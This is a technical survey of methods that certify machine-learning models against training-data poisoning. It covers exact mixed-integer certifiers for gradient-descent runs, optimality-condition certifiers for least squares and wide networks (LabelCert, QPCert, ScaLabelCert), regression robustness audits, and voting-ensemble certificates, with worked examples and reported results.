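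Putting many training steps into one problem helps little if the 0/1 variables may take fractional values. The linear version of the whole run gives 207.7, slightly worse than the exact one-step programs, although it takes about half as long. The quadratic version is a poor choice here because it needs more than nine hours for the whole run and improves on the linear version by less than 3%. Products of unknowns remain hard to optimise even when fractions are allowed.

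The mixed-integer linear version comes close to the exact one. In this experiment the features are known and the model is linear, so every product involves a doubtful label or a hinge-loss switch, both of which are 0/1 variables. The envelope should be exact for such products. The small remaining differences probably come from details of the encoding or, in the slower runs, from the time limit.

Retraining on all 128 datasets with one flipped label confirmed that each of the 20 limits from the exact whole-run program is reached by some flip. At this size, retraining is also much faster than the solver, which needed 54 minutes. The experiment tests the bounds on a problem small enough to have a known answer.

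### Why a longer horizon is not always tighter

In the table, the exact version worsens from 52.2 to 65.1 when the horizon grows from five steps to seven, and the mixed-integer linear version also gets worse. This is surprising because longer windows have fewer boxes between them, which would be expected to give tighter bounds.

The time limit explains most of this. When an optimisation runs out of time, its dual bound is looser than the optimum, and the next window starts from a wider box. The linear programs always finish quickly, and their widths fall steadily as the horizon grows. At a horizon of three, the mixed-integer linear relaxation is slightly tighter than the exact program it relaxes (78.2 against 79.0), which would be impossible if both had run to completion.

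Even without a time limit, a horizon of seven is not guaranteed to do better than a horizon of five. A horizon of seven places a box after step 7, while a horizon of five places boxes after steps 5 and 10, so neither analysis contains the other. The guarantee holds when each longer window consists of whole shorter windows, as a 14-step window consists of two 7-step windows.

The whole run is also faster to solve than the intermediate horizons. With ten parameters, each window takes 20 optimisations. Dividing the exact version's total time by the number of optimisations gives an average of about 1 second at a horizon of one, 542 at three, 911 at five and 1,696 at seven, but only 162 for the whole run. The whole run's 20 optimisations together took less time than the limit for a single one, so none of them can have timed out.

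A likely reason is that the whole run starts from known parameters. Once the solver fixes which label is wrong, ordinary arithmetic determines every later weight, and there are only 129 cases, including the one with no flip. In a later window the ten starting weights are also unknown, so fixing the label still leaves a ten-dimensional box to search. For a small model and a small budget, it therefore makes sense to try the whole run before any intermediate horizon. For longer runs, where the whole program is too large to solve, Sosnin and colleagues also describe overlapping windows, which make each new box depend on more of the preceding steps.

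### Exact limits do not give exact predictions

The box with a total width of 15.3 has exact sides, but it still contains combinations of weights that no dataset produces. Sosnin and colleagues drew the decision boundaries of all the models trained with one flipped label and compared them with the region where the box certifies predictions. They found a small gap, made up of points that every model classifies the same way but the box cannot certify.

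The same thing happens in the earlier example with four records and one allowed flip, where the lower limits of the two weights are both exact but come from different flips.

The remedy is to leave out the final box and make the test score the objective of the whole-run program, which requires a new optimisation for each test input.

### An objective for the whole test set

The exact certifier of Sosnin and colleagues can also answer one question about many test points at once, namely how many of them a single permitted dataset can make the model get wrong. Each test point gets a 0/1 variable p for its predicted class, with the constraint

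L(1 − p) ≤ score ≤ Up − ε(1 − p),

where L and U are limits on the score and ε is a small positive constant. If p = 1, the score must be at least zero. If p = 0, it must be at most −ε. The number of errors is the sum of 1 − p over the points whose true class is 1, plus the sum of p over the points whose true class is 0, and the solver maximises it. The paper prints the two sums the other way round, which would count correct predictions.

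Without the constant ε, a score of exactly zero could count as either class. But ε also excludes any dataset that produces a score between −ε and 0. Setting ε to zero includes these datasets and has little downside, because only exact ties are then ambiguous and the solver resolves them in the harmful direction.

Counting errors over the whole test set gives a different guarantee from certifying points one by one. In the four-record example, suppose the test points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with true label +1. Flipping record 1 makes the first weight negative, which makes the first prediction wrong, and flipping record 2 makes the second prediction wrong. Neither prediction can be certified, so the certified accuracy is 0%. But no single flip makes both predictions wrong, so every possible model gets at least one right, and the worst-case accuracy is 50%. The worst-case accuracy is more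 useful for judging a model as a whole, but someone relying on one particular prediction still needs a certificate for it.

The same constraints can be used with other objectives. For example, Sosnin and colleagues check whether altered data could stop training from converging by maximising the training loss summed over all the steps.

### Tightening the program

The limits L and U strongly affect how fast the dual bound improves. Suppose a test point of class 1 has a score of 4, so the prediction is correct. If U = 10 and p may be a fraction, the constraint allows p = 0.4, and the relaxation counts 0.6 of an error. With U = 5, p must be at least 0.8, and the relaxation counts at most 0.2. These spurious errors add up over the test set, and the solver has to remove them by branching.

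Sosnin and colleagues therefore tighten L and U before the main search by minimising and maximising the scores. Doing this for every test point would take two optimisations per point, each about as hard as the original problem. Instead, they add one stand-in input whose possible values include every test point, and find its lowest and highest scores. These are valid limits for all the test points. Grouping the points, for example by class, and using one stand-in per group gives tighter limits but takes two optimisations per group. Stopping these optimisations early still gives valid limits as long as the certifier uses their dual bounds.

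Replacing whole records calls for the alternative encoding from the section on constraints, which keeps the original records fixed and adds n substitutes, so that only the substitutes need wide limits. The training step then becomes

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (α/b) × [sum of (1 − sᵢ)gᵢ + sum of rᵢⱼhⱼ],

where gᵢ is the gradient of original record i, hⱼ is the gradient of substitute j, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if substitute j takes the place of record i. For each record, the rᵢⱼ must sum to sᵢ, so a removed record gets exactly one substitute. With 80 records and eight substitutes, only eight records have wide limits instead of 80, at the price of 640 extra 0/1 variables.

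Tighter limits help to prove that no dataset harms the model beyond a certain level. To find a harmful dataset, Sosnin and colleagues use a separate method, local search by retraining. Because the data determine the weights, this search changes only the data, whereas a general-purpose solver also treats the weights as variables to explore. The search starts from the solver's best solution so far and makes small swaps, restoring a few altered records and altering as many others to stay within the budget. It retrains on many such datasets in parallel on a graphics processor. If one of them harms the model more than the solver's best solution does, the search passes it to the solver. Otherwise it tries larger swaps.

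The number of candidates grows quickly. With eight flips among 100 labels, there are 736 ways to swap one flip and 117,208 ways to swap two. As noted earlier, the search can cover every permitted dataset only for budgets of up to about four flips, where it can prove the optimum without the solver.

### What a timed-out run still proves

Because the dual bound is valid throughout the search, stopping early weakens the certificate without making it false. Suppose a test set has 40 points, and after an hour the best solution found has 9 errors and the dual bound is 14.6. The number of errors must be whole, so no permitted dataset causes more than 14. The model is therefore guaranteed to classify at least 26 of the 40 points correctly, or 65%. The true worst-case accuracy is between 65% and 77.5%, the accuracy after training on the dataset that gives 9 errors.

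Training on that dataset has the effect the solver computed, up to the solver's rounding tolerance, because the program describes training exactly. The dataset is a proven worst case only once the dual bound has fallen to the value it achieves. Conversely, any known poisoning attack can give the solver a starting solution.

### Results on Iris, Diabetes and Halfmoons

Sosnin and colleagues tested the exact certifier on three datasets, with a limit of one hour and eight processor threads per problem. The formulation covers ReLU networks, but all the experiments used linear models.

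| Dataset | Training records | Test records | Features | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two species | 80 | 20 | 4 | Replace up to 8 records |
| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | 10 | Shift up to 50 target values by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 40 | 9, expanded from 2 | Flip up to n labels |

They compared these improvements on the Iris dataset. The tightening step narrowed the score limits considerably, and separate variables for the substitutes narrowed them further. Both made the dual bound converge faster but had little effect on the best dataset found. Local search found strong attacks quickly and greatly reduced the time needed to prove optimality.

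On Diabetes, where the model predicts how far the disease has progressed, the solver found the 50 changes that maximise the average training loss. The loss on the altered data oscillates instead of settling. There are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 50 records out of 320, too many to retrain on each. But the problem is easier than its size suggests, because with known features, a linear model and squared-error loss, the gradient is linear in the target values. Every training step is then an ordinary linear constraint with no hinge-loss switches, and the products appear only in the objective.

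On Halfmoons, the solver proved optimality within the hour only for budgets below six flips. For six or more, the relaxation is weaker, and the dual bound gives a sound limit that is not proven exact. Five flips allow 79 million datasets, so trying them all in an hour would take about 22,000 retrainings a second. The local search can find the exact result by itself for budgets up to about four, so the solver adds an exact result only for five flips. It also supplies bounds for larger budgets, where retraining cannot prove anything in a reasonable time.

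Interval methods and MIBP-Cert gave a certified accuracy of 0% in these settings, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets. Part of the contrast may also come from the measure, because a certifier that checks each test point separately can give 0% even when no single dataset would spoil every prediction, as in the example of two test points above.

Sosnin and colleagues also state that their bounds are never weaker than those of existing incomplete methods, even after a timeout, because the program's big-M constants come from the same kind of analysis. This is true for the method that supplied the constants, but not necessarily for a certifier that solves each step exactly. On the half-moons data, one-step exact programs gave narrower parameter bounds (198.5) than the linear relaxation of the whole run (207.7). Adding the step-by-step bounds to the whole-run program as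 constraints would restore the guarantee.

Larger models still depend on the looser methods. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, describe the exact constructions as available for "particular linear models". They use parameter bounds to limit the gap between a model's training loss and its loss on new data. Their experiments include classifiers trained on the outputs of language models with one to two billion parameters. For these classifiers they use interval bounds, which took a constant multiple of the normal training time to compute but became looser with more layers and training steps.

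## Certifying from the finished model's optimality conditions

A program that contains every training step grows with the length of the run. For some models, the steps can be left out because training ends at a known optimum, which satisfies equations that don't depend on how training got there. A certifier can write those equations with the doubtful data as unknowns. The certificate then covers a model that has reached the optimum, but not necessarily one whose training stopped early.

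### Changed labels in least squares

Least-squares regression chooses the coefficients θ that minimise the sum of squared differences between predictions and labels. Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where each row of X holds one record's features and y holds the labels. The prediction for a test input x is therefore

xᵀθ = zy, with z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The row z contains one weight per training record and depends on the features but not on the labels. If label i changes by δ, the prediction changes by zᵢδ, whatever happens to the other labels. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) uses this independence to find the worst k label changes by sorting.

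Suppose a company fits a straight line to the salaries of five employees and uses it to predict the salary of a new employee with five years' experience. Employees 1, 3 and 4 are women, whose fair salaries may be up to $10,000 higher than recorded. The two men's salaries may be off by up to $2,000 either way. Amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

| Employee | Years | Salary | Weight zᵢ | Permitted change | Largest rise in prediction | Largest fall |
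|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | −0.2 | 0 to 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 54 | 0 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 61 | 0.2 | 0 to 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 0.4 | 0 to 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 71 | 0.6 | −2 to 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The prediction from the recorded salaries is 70.4. If at most one salary is wrong, the highest possible prediction is 70.4 + 4 = 74.4 and the lowest is 70.4 − 2 = 68.4. If two may be wrong, the two largest rises give 76.4 and the two largest falls give 67.2. With a tolerance of 5, the prediction is safe against one wrong salary but not against two, because raising salaries 3 and 4 by 10 each increases it by 6.

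The effects add up, as in the earlier four-record example, so this discrete threat model needs no integer solver. A cap on changes within a group is almost as easy to handle. The certifier works down the sorted list and skips any record whose group has reached its cap.

Sorting has to be repeated for each test input, because z depends on x. Meyer and colleagues also give a faster version that bounds each coefficient once and then uses interval arithmetic for every test input. It certified 10,000 people in an income dataset in 22 seconds, compared with 442 seconds for the exact method. However, its bounds are looser, as is usual with a box. With one wrong salary in the example, the box gives predictions from 59.4 to 83.4, a range four times as wide as the true one. This is because it combines the highest starting salary, which comes from a change to employee 1, with the steepest slope, which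 comes from a change to employee 4, although only one salary is wrong.

For classification, Meyer and colleagues code the two classes as 0 and 1 and fit the same regression. The exact method gave these certification rates:

| Labels that may be wrong | Handwritten ones and sevens | COMPAS | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 91.1% |
| 0.5% | 93.1% | 85.2% | 67.8% |
| 1% | 84.4% | 72.8% | 50.7% |
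| 2% | 60.8% | 46.6% | 23.3% |
| 3% | 38.8% | 31.9% | 12.1% |

COMPAS contains criminal-justice records. The income data come from Wisconsin, where 2.6% of the records belong to Black people and 92.7% to White people. Certification rates differed widely between the two groups in Wisconsin, but much less in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, where the data are more balanced. Meyer and colleagues suspect that better representation makes predictions more robust, but they have not established this.

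They list their reliance on the closed-form solution as a major limitation, but it matters less for label changes in a linear model. As in the Diabetes experiment, every gradient step is linear, so the prediction after any fixed number of steps is linear in the labels, and sorting still works with different weights.

### From a wide network to a support vector machine

Classifiers trained with the hinge loss don't have this linearity, because changing one label can alter how much every other record counts. Their optimum is still well understood, and in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) use that optimum to certify very wide neural networks with a method called LabelCert.

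The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one record affects the network's output for another. Let ∇f(xᵢ) be the gradient of the output for record i with respect to the network's parameters. A small training step on record j moves the parameters along ∇f(xⱼ), which changes the output for record i in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. The kernel Qᵢⱼ is the average of this inner product over random initial parameters. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is x, so the kernel is the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ.

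In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little during training that the kernel hardly changes. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is constant, and the kernel matrix determines the outcome of training.

The second idea is the support vector machine in its kernel form. It gives every training record a multiplier αᵢ between 0 and a constant C, and computes the score of a test input t as

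sum of yᵢαᵢQₜᵢ over all training records.

The sign of the score is the predicted class. Training chooses the multipliers that minimise

−(sum of αᵢ) + ½ × (sum of yᵢyⱼαᵢαⱼQᵢⱼ over all pairs).

A small C means strong regularisation. Chen and colleagues had earlier shown that an infinitely wide network, trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer's weights, reaches the same solution as a support vector machine that uses the network's tangent kernel. A certificate for either model therefore also applies to the other.

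### Replacing training by its optimality conditions

The certification problem now has two levels. The outer level chooses the labels that hurt the prediction most, and the inner level trains on those labels. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for an optimum under constraints, turn the inner level into constraints. Define a record's margin as its label times its score. The conditions then say:

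| Multiplier | Margin of the record |
|---|---|
| αᵢ = 0 | At least 1 |
| αᵢ between 0 and C | Exactly 1 |
| αᵢ = C | At most 1 |

The training problem is convex whatever the labels are, so any multipliers that meet these conditions are optimal.

For example, suppose two training records each have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other. A test input has kernel value 0.9 with the first record and 0.6 with the second, and C = 1.

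| Labels | Multipliers | Margins | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| +1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3 |
| −1, +1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.3 |

Flipping either label raises both multipliers from 2/3 to 1. A flip therefore doesn't have a fixed effect for each record, and sorting records by their individual effects is no longer guaranteed to find the worst case.

LabelCert encodes the conditions with two 0/1 variables per record:

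- margin of i = 1 + uᵢ − vᵢ
- 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ Mᵢsᵢ and αᵢ ≤ C(1 − sᵢ)
- 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ Nᵢtᵢ and αᵢ ≥ Ctᵢ

Mᵢ and Nᵢ are big-M constants. Setting sᵢ = 1 selects the first row of the table of conditions, and setting tᵢ = 1 selects the last. If both are 0, the margin must be exactly 1. Sabanayagam and colleagues derive safe values for Mᵢ and Nᵢ from the kernel. The absolute value of a score cannot exceed C times the sum of |Qᵢⱼ| over j, so Mᵢ can be that bound minus 1 and Nᵢ can be that bound plus 1. In the example, Mᵢ is 0.5 and Nᵢ is 2.5.

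The margin still contains products of unknowns, since it equals y′ᵢ times the sum of y′ⱼαⱼQᵢⱼ. Every such product involves a label, which takes only two values, so its McCormick envelope is exact. For zⱼ = y′ⱼαⱼ the envelope is

−αⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ αⱼ, and αⱼ − C(1 − y′ⱼ) ≤ zⱼ ≤ C(1 + y′ⱼ) − αⱼ.

A similar set of constraints linearizes the remaining product y′ᵢzⱼ for each pair of records. The result is a mixed-integer linear program whose minimum is the smallest margin by which the predicted class can win at the test input. The program uses no relaxation, so the certificate is exact for the support vector machine.

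With m labelled records, the program has 3m binary variables, one for each label and two for each record's conditions. Its size does not depend on the number of training steps or network parameters. Because the labels are explicit variables, a user could replace the plain budget with a cap per group or a rule about careless annotators.

### Results on graphs

The program's size depends on the number of labels, which suits graph datasets where most nodes are unlabelled. In a citation network, for example, nodes are papers, edges are citations, and the task is to infer each paper's field from a few labelled papers. Graph neural networks do this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours.

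Sabanayagam and colleagues used ten labelled nodes per class in most experiments. One dataset has 1,245 nodes and consists of the two largest classes of Cora-ML, a network of machine-learning papers. When one of its 20 labels could be wrong, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, which spreads predictions along the edges, 52.8% for GraphSAGE, which sums over neighbours, and 22.7% for an ordinary network that ignores the graph. The ranking varied between datasets. Because the certificates are exact, these differences reflect the models and not how tightly the method bounds each one.

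With four wrong labels out of 20, no prediction of any graph network could be certified individually. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also compute a collective certificate, which counts how many predictions a single set of flips can change. The whole-test-set objective in the previous section counts the same thing. On 50 randomly chosen test nodes, every graph network they plotted for this dataset kept more than 40% of its predictions under the worst four flips.

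The table gives the share of predictions guaranteed to stay the same for a graph convolutional network, a standard graph model that averages over each node's neighbours. Polblogs is a network of political blogs and has no node features.

| Wrong labels allowed, out of 20 | Cora-ML, two classes | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
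| 5 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 4.4% |

The share falls quickly, stays almost level at middle budgets and then collapses. The plateau is weaker elsewhere. On two classes of Citeseer, another citation network, the share falls fairly steadily from 65.6% at a budget of 5% to 21.6% at 30%. Sabanayagam and colleagues leave the cause of the plateau open, but its level suggests one possibility. With two classes of similar size, a few flips may be enough to make the model predict the same class for every node. Nodes already assigned to that class keep their predictions, and changing those would require reversing what the model has learned about both classes, which takes many more flips.

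Individual certificates for the two-class citation datasets took seconds to minutes. Collective ones took 4.2 hours on average for Cora-ML and up to three days. With only 20 labels, trying every set of flips is more feasible than Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest when they call it infeasible beyond one or two flips. Up to six flips allow 60,460 labellings, out of 1,048,576 in total. Each labelling requires solving a problem with 20 multipliers and the same kernel. At 1,000 retrainings a second, trying all of them would take about 18 minutes and settle both individual and collective certification for every budget and test node.

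The solver has a clearer advantage with more labels. The full Citeseer dataset has six classes and 120 labels in these experiments, so three wrong labels already allow more than 35 million datasets. LabelCert handles several classes by training one support vector machine per class against the rest. Exact certificates took from 1 to 30 minutes each, but they certified little:

| Labels that may be wrong | Graph convolutional network | Same network without the ReLU |
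|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 35.3% |
| 2% | 0% | 9.3% |
| 3% | 0% | 0.7% |

A looser version lets the attacker choose different flips for each class's machine. Its certified accuracy was the same or at most 0.6 percentage points lower. It also ran on the full Cora-ML dataset, where the exact version was too slow, at about 20 minutes per node.

### What fails at finite width

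These results all apply to infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has w units, its output differs from the support vector machine's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with probability approaching 1 as w grows. Nobody has worked out the constants, so the bound can't be calculated for an actual network.

Sabanayagam and colleagues say that the certificate becomes incomplete when the network isn't wide enough. It may also become unsound, which is more serious. If the support vector machine's smallest margin is 0.1 and the network's output can differ from the support vector machine's by 0.2, the network may change its prediction on a permitted dataset despite the certificate. A user who needs a proof can deploy the support vector machine itself, for which the guarantee is deterministic.

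### Changed features

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to features instead of labels, using a method called QPCert that came before LabelCert. Features affect the support vector machine only through the kernel, so QPCert first computes how far each kernel entry can change.

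For these networks the kernel depends on the features through the inner products xᵢ·xⱼ. If each of the d features of both records may move by up to δ, write the changes as eᵢ and eⱼ. Then

(xᵢ + eᵢ)·(xⱼ + eⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ + eᵢ·xⱼ + xᵢ·eⱼ + eᵢ·eⱼ.

The last three terms are at most δ times the sum of the absolute values in xⱼ, δ times the same sum for xᵢ, and δ²d. QPCert uses these limits in the kernel formula to compute a lower limit Lᵢⱼ and an upper limit Uᵢⱼ for each entry.

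The optimality conditions now contain products αⱼQᵢⱼ of two continuous unknowns, which linear constraints can't represent exactly. QPCert replaces each product with a new variable that may lie anywhere between αⱼLᵢⱼ and αⱼUᵢⱼ. This relaxation keeps the certificate sound but lets the kernel entries vary independently, even though they depend on the same features. Suppose a doubtful record has a single feature x between 1 and 3, and its kernel entries with two other records are x and −x. The two entries always sum to 0, but separate limits allow any sum from −2 to 2.

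QPCert doesn't enforce a budget either. It treats every record outside a trusted set as changed, which Gosch and colleagues acknowledge is too pessimistic when many records are unverified but few are wrong. The method can also cover backdoor attacks, which change the test input as well as the training data.

On two-class subsets of Cora-ML and of a Wikipedia network, QPCert certified some predictions even when the features of every labelled node could change. Gosch and colleagues compared its guarantees with the damage done by an attack that follows gradients through training. The gap between them was small for small feature changes and grew for larger ones. Some of it may exist because the attack misses the worst case, but Gosch and colleagues think QPCert's separate treatment of kernel entries can explain it.

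### An exact answer in polynomial time

LabelCert becomes much easier if the labels can't affect the multipliers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* proves that this happens when

C × (largest row sum of |Qᵢⱼ|) ≤ 1.

No record's margin can then exceed 1. Raising a multiplier never makes the training objective worse, so every multiplier reaches its maximum, C. In the two-record example the row sums are 1.5, so the condition is C ≤ 2/3. At C = 2/3 both multipliers equal 2/3 for every labelling in the table, whereas at C = 1 they changed.

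The score is now C times the sum of yᵢQₜᵢ, which is linear in the labels, as in least squares. The method, called ScaLabelCert, therefore only has to sort the labels by their effect and flip them in that order until the prediction changes. This gives an exact result in time proportional to n log n for n records.

With several classes, ScaLabelCert finds the fewest label flips that make each rival class overtake the originally predicted one. The smallest of these numbers is exactly how many flips it takes to change the prediction. Each calculation ignores the other classes, but this doesn't affect the result, because if a third class ends up on top, the prediction has still changed.

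ScaLabelCert also covers wide networks trained with a regularised squared-error loss. These behave like kernel regression, whose prediction is linear in the labels for any strength of regularisation. Sorting therefore works without a condition on C, but computing the weights requires the kernel between all pairs of training records. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries. The experiments without an ensemble apply kernel regression only to images of handwritten ones and sevens.

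The version with a small C doesn't need the full matrix, because the sign of the score is the same for every C that meets the condition. On CIFAR-10, it certified some predictions against up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the training set. It also certified more than interval bounds did for a linear layer trained on the same features, although the two models differed. *EnsembleCert*, in the same paper, combines such certificates across an ensemble.

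The condition on C changes the model as well as the analysis. When every multiplier is equal, the classifier is a weighted vote among the training records, and no record counts for more because it is hard to classify. The CIFAR-10 network also has no nonlinear activation, so its kernel is essentially the inner product of two feature vectors. Each class's score then compares the test image with the sum of that class's training images in feature space. This simple classifier can do well because the features come from SimCLR, a network trained without labels, so wrong labels cannot affect them. The paper reports that accuracy remains competitive at small C. The difficulty with finite width remains and may be worse at small C, because in a more detailed version of the bound by Sabanayagam and colleagues, the possible difference between the network and the support vector machine is proportional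 to 1/C.

### Removing records from a regression

Economists ask a related question when a study's conclusion rests on one regression coefficient, such as the effect of a loan programme on income. They want to know how few records someone would have to remove to reverse the coefficient's sign.

Removal is harder than changing labels, even in least squares. If rᵢ is the difference between record i's label and its prediction, removing a set of records lowers the coefficients by

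(XᵀX − sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ × (sum of xᵢrᵢ),

where both sums run over the removed records. The second factor adds up record by record, but the first depends on the whole set. Two records with the same extreme feature value can hide each other's influence, so that removing either one barely moves the line and removing both swings it.

Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, encode the optimum directly. Let wᵢ be 1 if record i stays and 0 if it goes. The coefficients β are optimal for the remaining records if the gradient is zero, which means that for every feature j

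sum of wᵢxᵢⱼ(xᵢ·β − yᵢ) = 0.

For a coefficient that is positive on the full data, Freund and Hopkins require it to be zero or negative and use the solver to maximize the number of records kept. The constraints contain products of the record weights wᵢ and the regression coefficients β. Gurobi often finds good solutions faster if the wᵢ may be fractions, so they allow fractions, then drop every record with a weight below 1 and refit the regression to confirm that the sign changes.

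Any set of records whose removal reverses the sign gives an upper bound on the minimum number of removals, but only the dual bound can rule out a smaller set. The solver's upper and lower bounds were equal for seven randomised trials of microcredit, each with thousands or tens of thousands of records, and within 1% of each other on most two-feature problems from the Boston Housing dataset.

With more features, the dual bound often gave no useful lower limit. In a study of incarceration with 504 records and 48 features, the original researchers had used a heuristic and reported that at least 19% of the data would have to be removed. The heuristic had found one sufficient set, which the researchers treated as the smallest. Freund and Hopkins found a set of less than 6%, but the solver couldn't show that it was the smallest. The solver also gave no useful lower limit for 1,000 synthetic records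 with a strong linear trend, even though they had only four features.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, obtain lower limits without a solver. Their algorithm ACRE splits the effect of removing records into a sum of individual effects and a part due to interactions, then bounds the interactions for all sets of a given size at once. One-hot features are a problem because removing every record in a category leaves its coefficient undetermined. A second algorithm, OHARE, handles one categorical feature separately with dynamic programming. Both algorithms are sound for any dataset, and their running time grows roughly with the square of the number of records.

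The audit covered 14 regressions from three published studies. The table shows results for the study of economic growth estimates in democracies and dictatorships, and the most extreme results from the other two.

| Regression | Records | Features | Removals proved necessary | Removals known to suffice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth estimates | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 | 25 seconds |
| Cash transfers, least robust of six | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 6 seconds |
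| Cash transfers, most robust of six | 10,368 | 18 | 178 | 555 | 29 seconds |
| Health insurance, least robust of seven | 21,881 | 18 | 21 | 72 | 7 min 39 s |
| Health insurance, most robust of seven | 23,361 | 18 | 77 | 257 | 9 min 5 s |

For the growth study, Freund and Hopkins's solver had found that removing about 3% of the records is enough to reverse the sign, but it gave no lower limit on how many removals are necessary. OHARE proves that at least 29 removals, or 0.7% of the records, are needed. Across the 14 regressions, the number of removals known to be enough is between 1 and 3.8 times the number proved necessary. In one cash-transfer regression the two numbers are equal, so the minimum needed to change the conclusion is exactly five households' records out of 4,543.

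These audits certify the sign of a coefficient, not a prediction. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the same mathematics covers predictions, because their bounds apply to the coefficients' inner product with any vector, including a new person's features. Their experiments don't include this case. Certifying predictions would also be harder for people described by categorical answers, because OHARE accepts only vectors that leave out the one-hot entries, and ACRE, which accepts any vector, gives poor bounds on one-hot data.

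## Certifying discrete changes without an integer solver

The certifiers in the previous sections work out which models a given learner could have produced. Certification is easier if we can choose a learner that lets each record influence only a small part of the final model. It then reduces to counting, and the count is much the same for a flipped label, a missing answer or a replaced record.

### Votes among separately trained models

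*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains one model on each part and predicts by vote. Adding or removing a record changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote, 70 for class A and 30 for class B, with ties going to A. Each model that switches from A to B narrows the gap of 40 by two. After 20 switches the vote is 50 to 50 and A still wins, but one more switch changes the prediction. The prediction is therefore safe against 20 added or removed records. In general the certified number is

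(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

An altered record may count as one change or two. Levine and Feizi assign records to parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a record's content into a part number. Editing a record can move it to another part, which can change two votes, so the example is safe against only ten altered records. If the rule uses only information that is beyond doubt, such as a respondent's number, the record stays in its part and the example is safe against 20. For label flips, Levine and Feizi sort the records without using the labels and divide them by their place in that order, so a flip never moves a record to another part.

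The certificate doesn't depend on how a record was changed, so it covers missing one-hot answers and linked changes without needing constraints to describe them. It can't cover small errors in every record, because those could change every vote. A user can also choose the parts to match the threat model. In the earlier example of three annotators, one of whom may have been careless, training a separate model on each annotator's records means that up to 100 wrong labels can affect only one vote, so they can't change the prediction if all three models agree.

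The price is that each model learns from a fraction of the data. For label flips the loss is smaller, because every model can still use all the features and only the labels need splitting. Levine and Feizi report how many changes at least half of the test images withstand:

| Dataset | Records added or removed | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | over 500 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 9 | over 300 |
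| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

Sosnin and colleagues compared the label-flip version of the vote with their interval bounds on MNIST. The vote gave higher certified accuracy at every budget they tested, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while the interval bounds took a few seconds. Sosnin and colleagues copied the vote's results from the original paper, which used larger models than theirs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the certification method.

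A refinement called Finite Aggregation lets the parts overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into kd pieces and copies each piece into d of kd training sets. Two altered records may then affect some of the same models, so together they can change fewer votes than the sum of what each could change alone. Further refinements of this kind may gain little. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting over parts is already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, if the conjecture holds and the models learn from as little data as possible.

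### Counting the flips each voter needs

The vote count assumes that a single flip can change any model's vote. This caps the certificate at half the number of models, so ten models can certify at most five flips, and users have to split their data into hundreds of parts to certify many flips.

EnsembleCert, from *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drops the assumption. It computes, for each model and each class, the fewest label flips that would make the model predict that class. In the vote of 70 to 30, suppose ten of the models for A would switch after one flip and the other 60 only after five. Switching 21 models then takes at least 10 + 11 × 5 = 65 flips, so the prediction is safe against 64 flips instead of 20.

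With two classes, the certifier picks the models whose votes change with the fewest flips. With more classes, moving a vote from A to the rival narrows the gap between them by two, while moving it to a third class narrows the gap by one but may take fewer flips. Finding the combination that takes the fewest flips is a knapsack problem, which dynamic programming solves in time proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of models.

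On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. The paper reports a gain of up to 26.5%. On MNIST, the medians were 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Both results come from kernel regression with strong regularisation, which makes each model's prediction hard to change. With weak regularisation, using more parts helped. When the parts are very small, one flip can change a model's prediction, so EnsembleCert gives the same result as the plain vote count.

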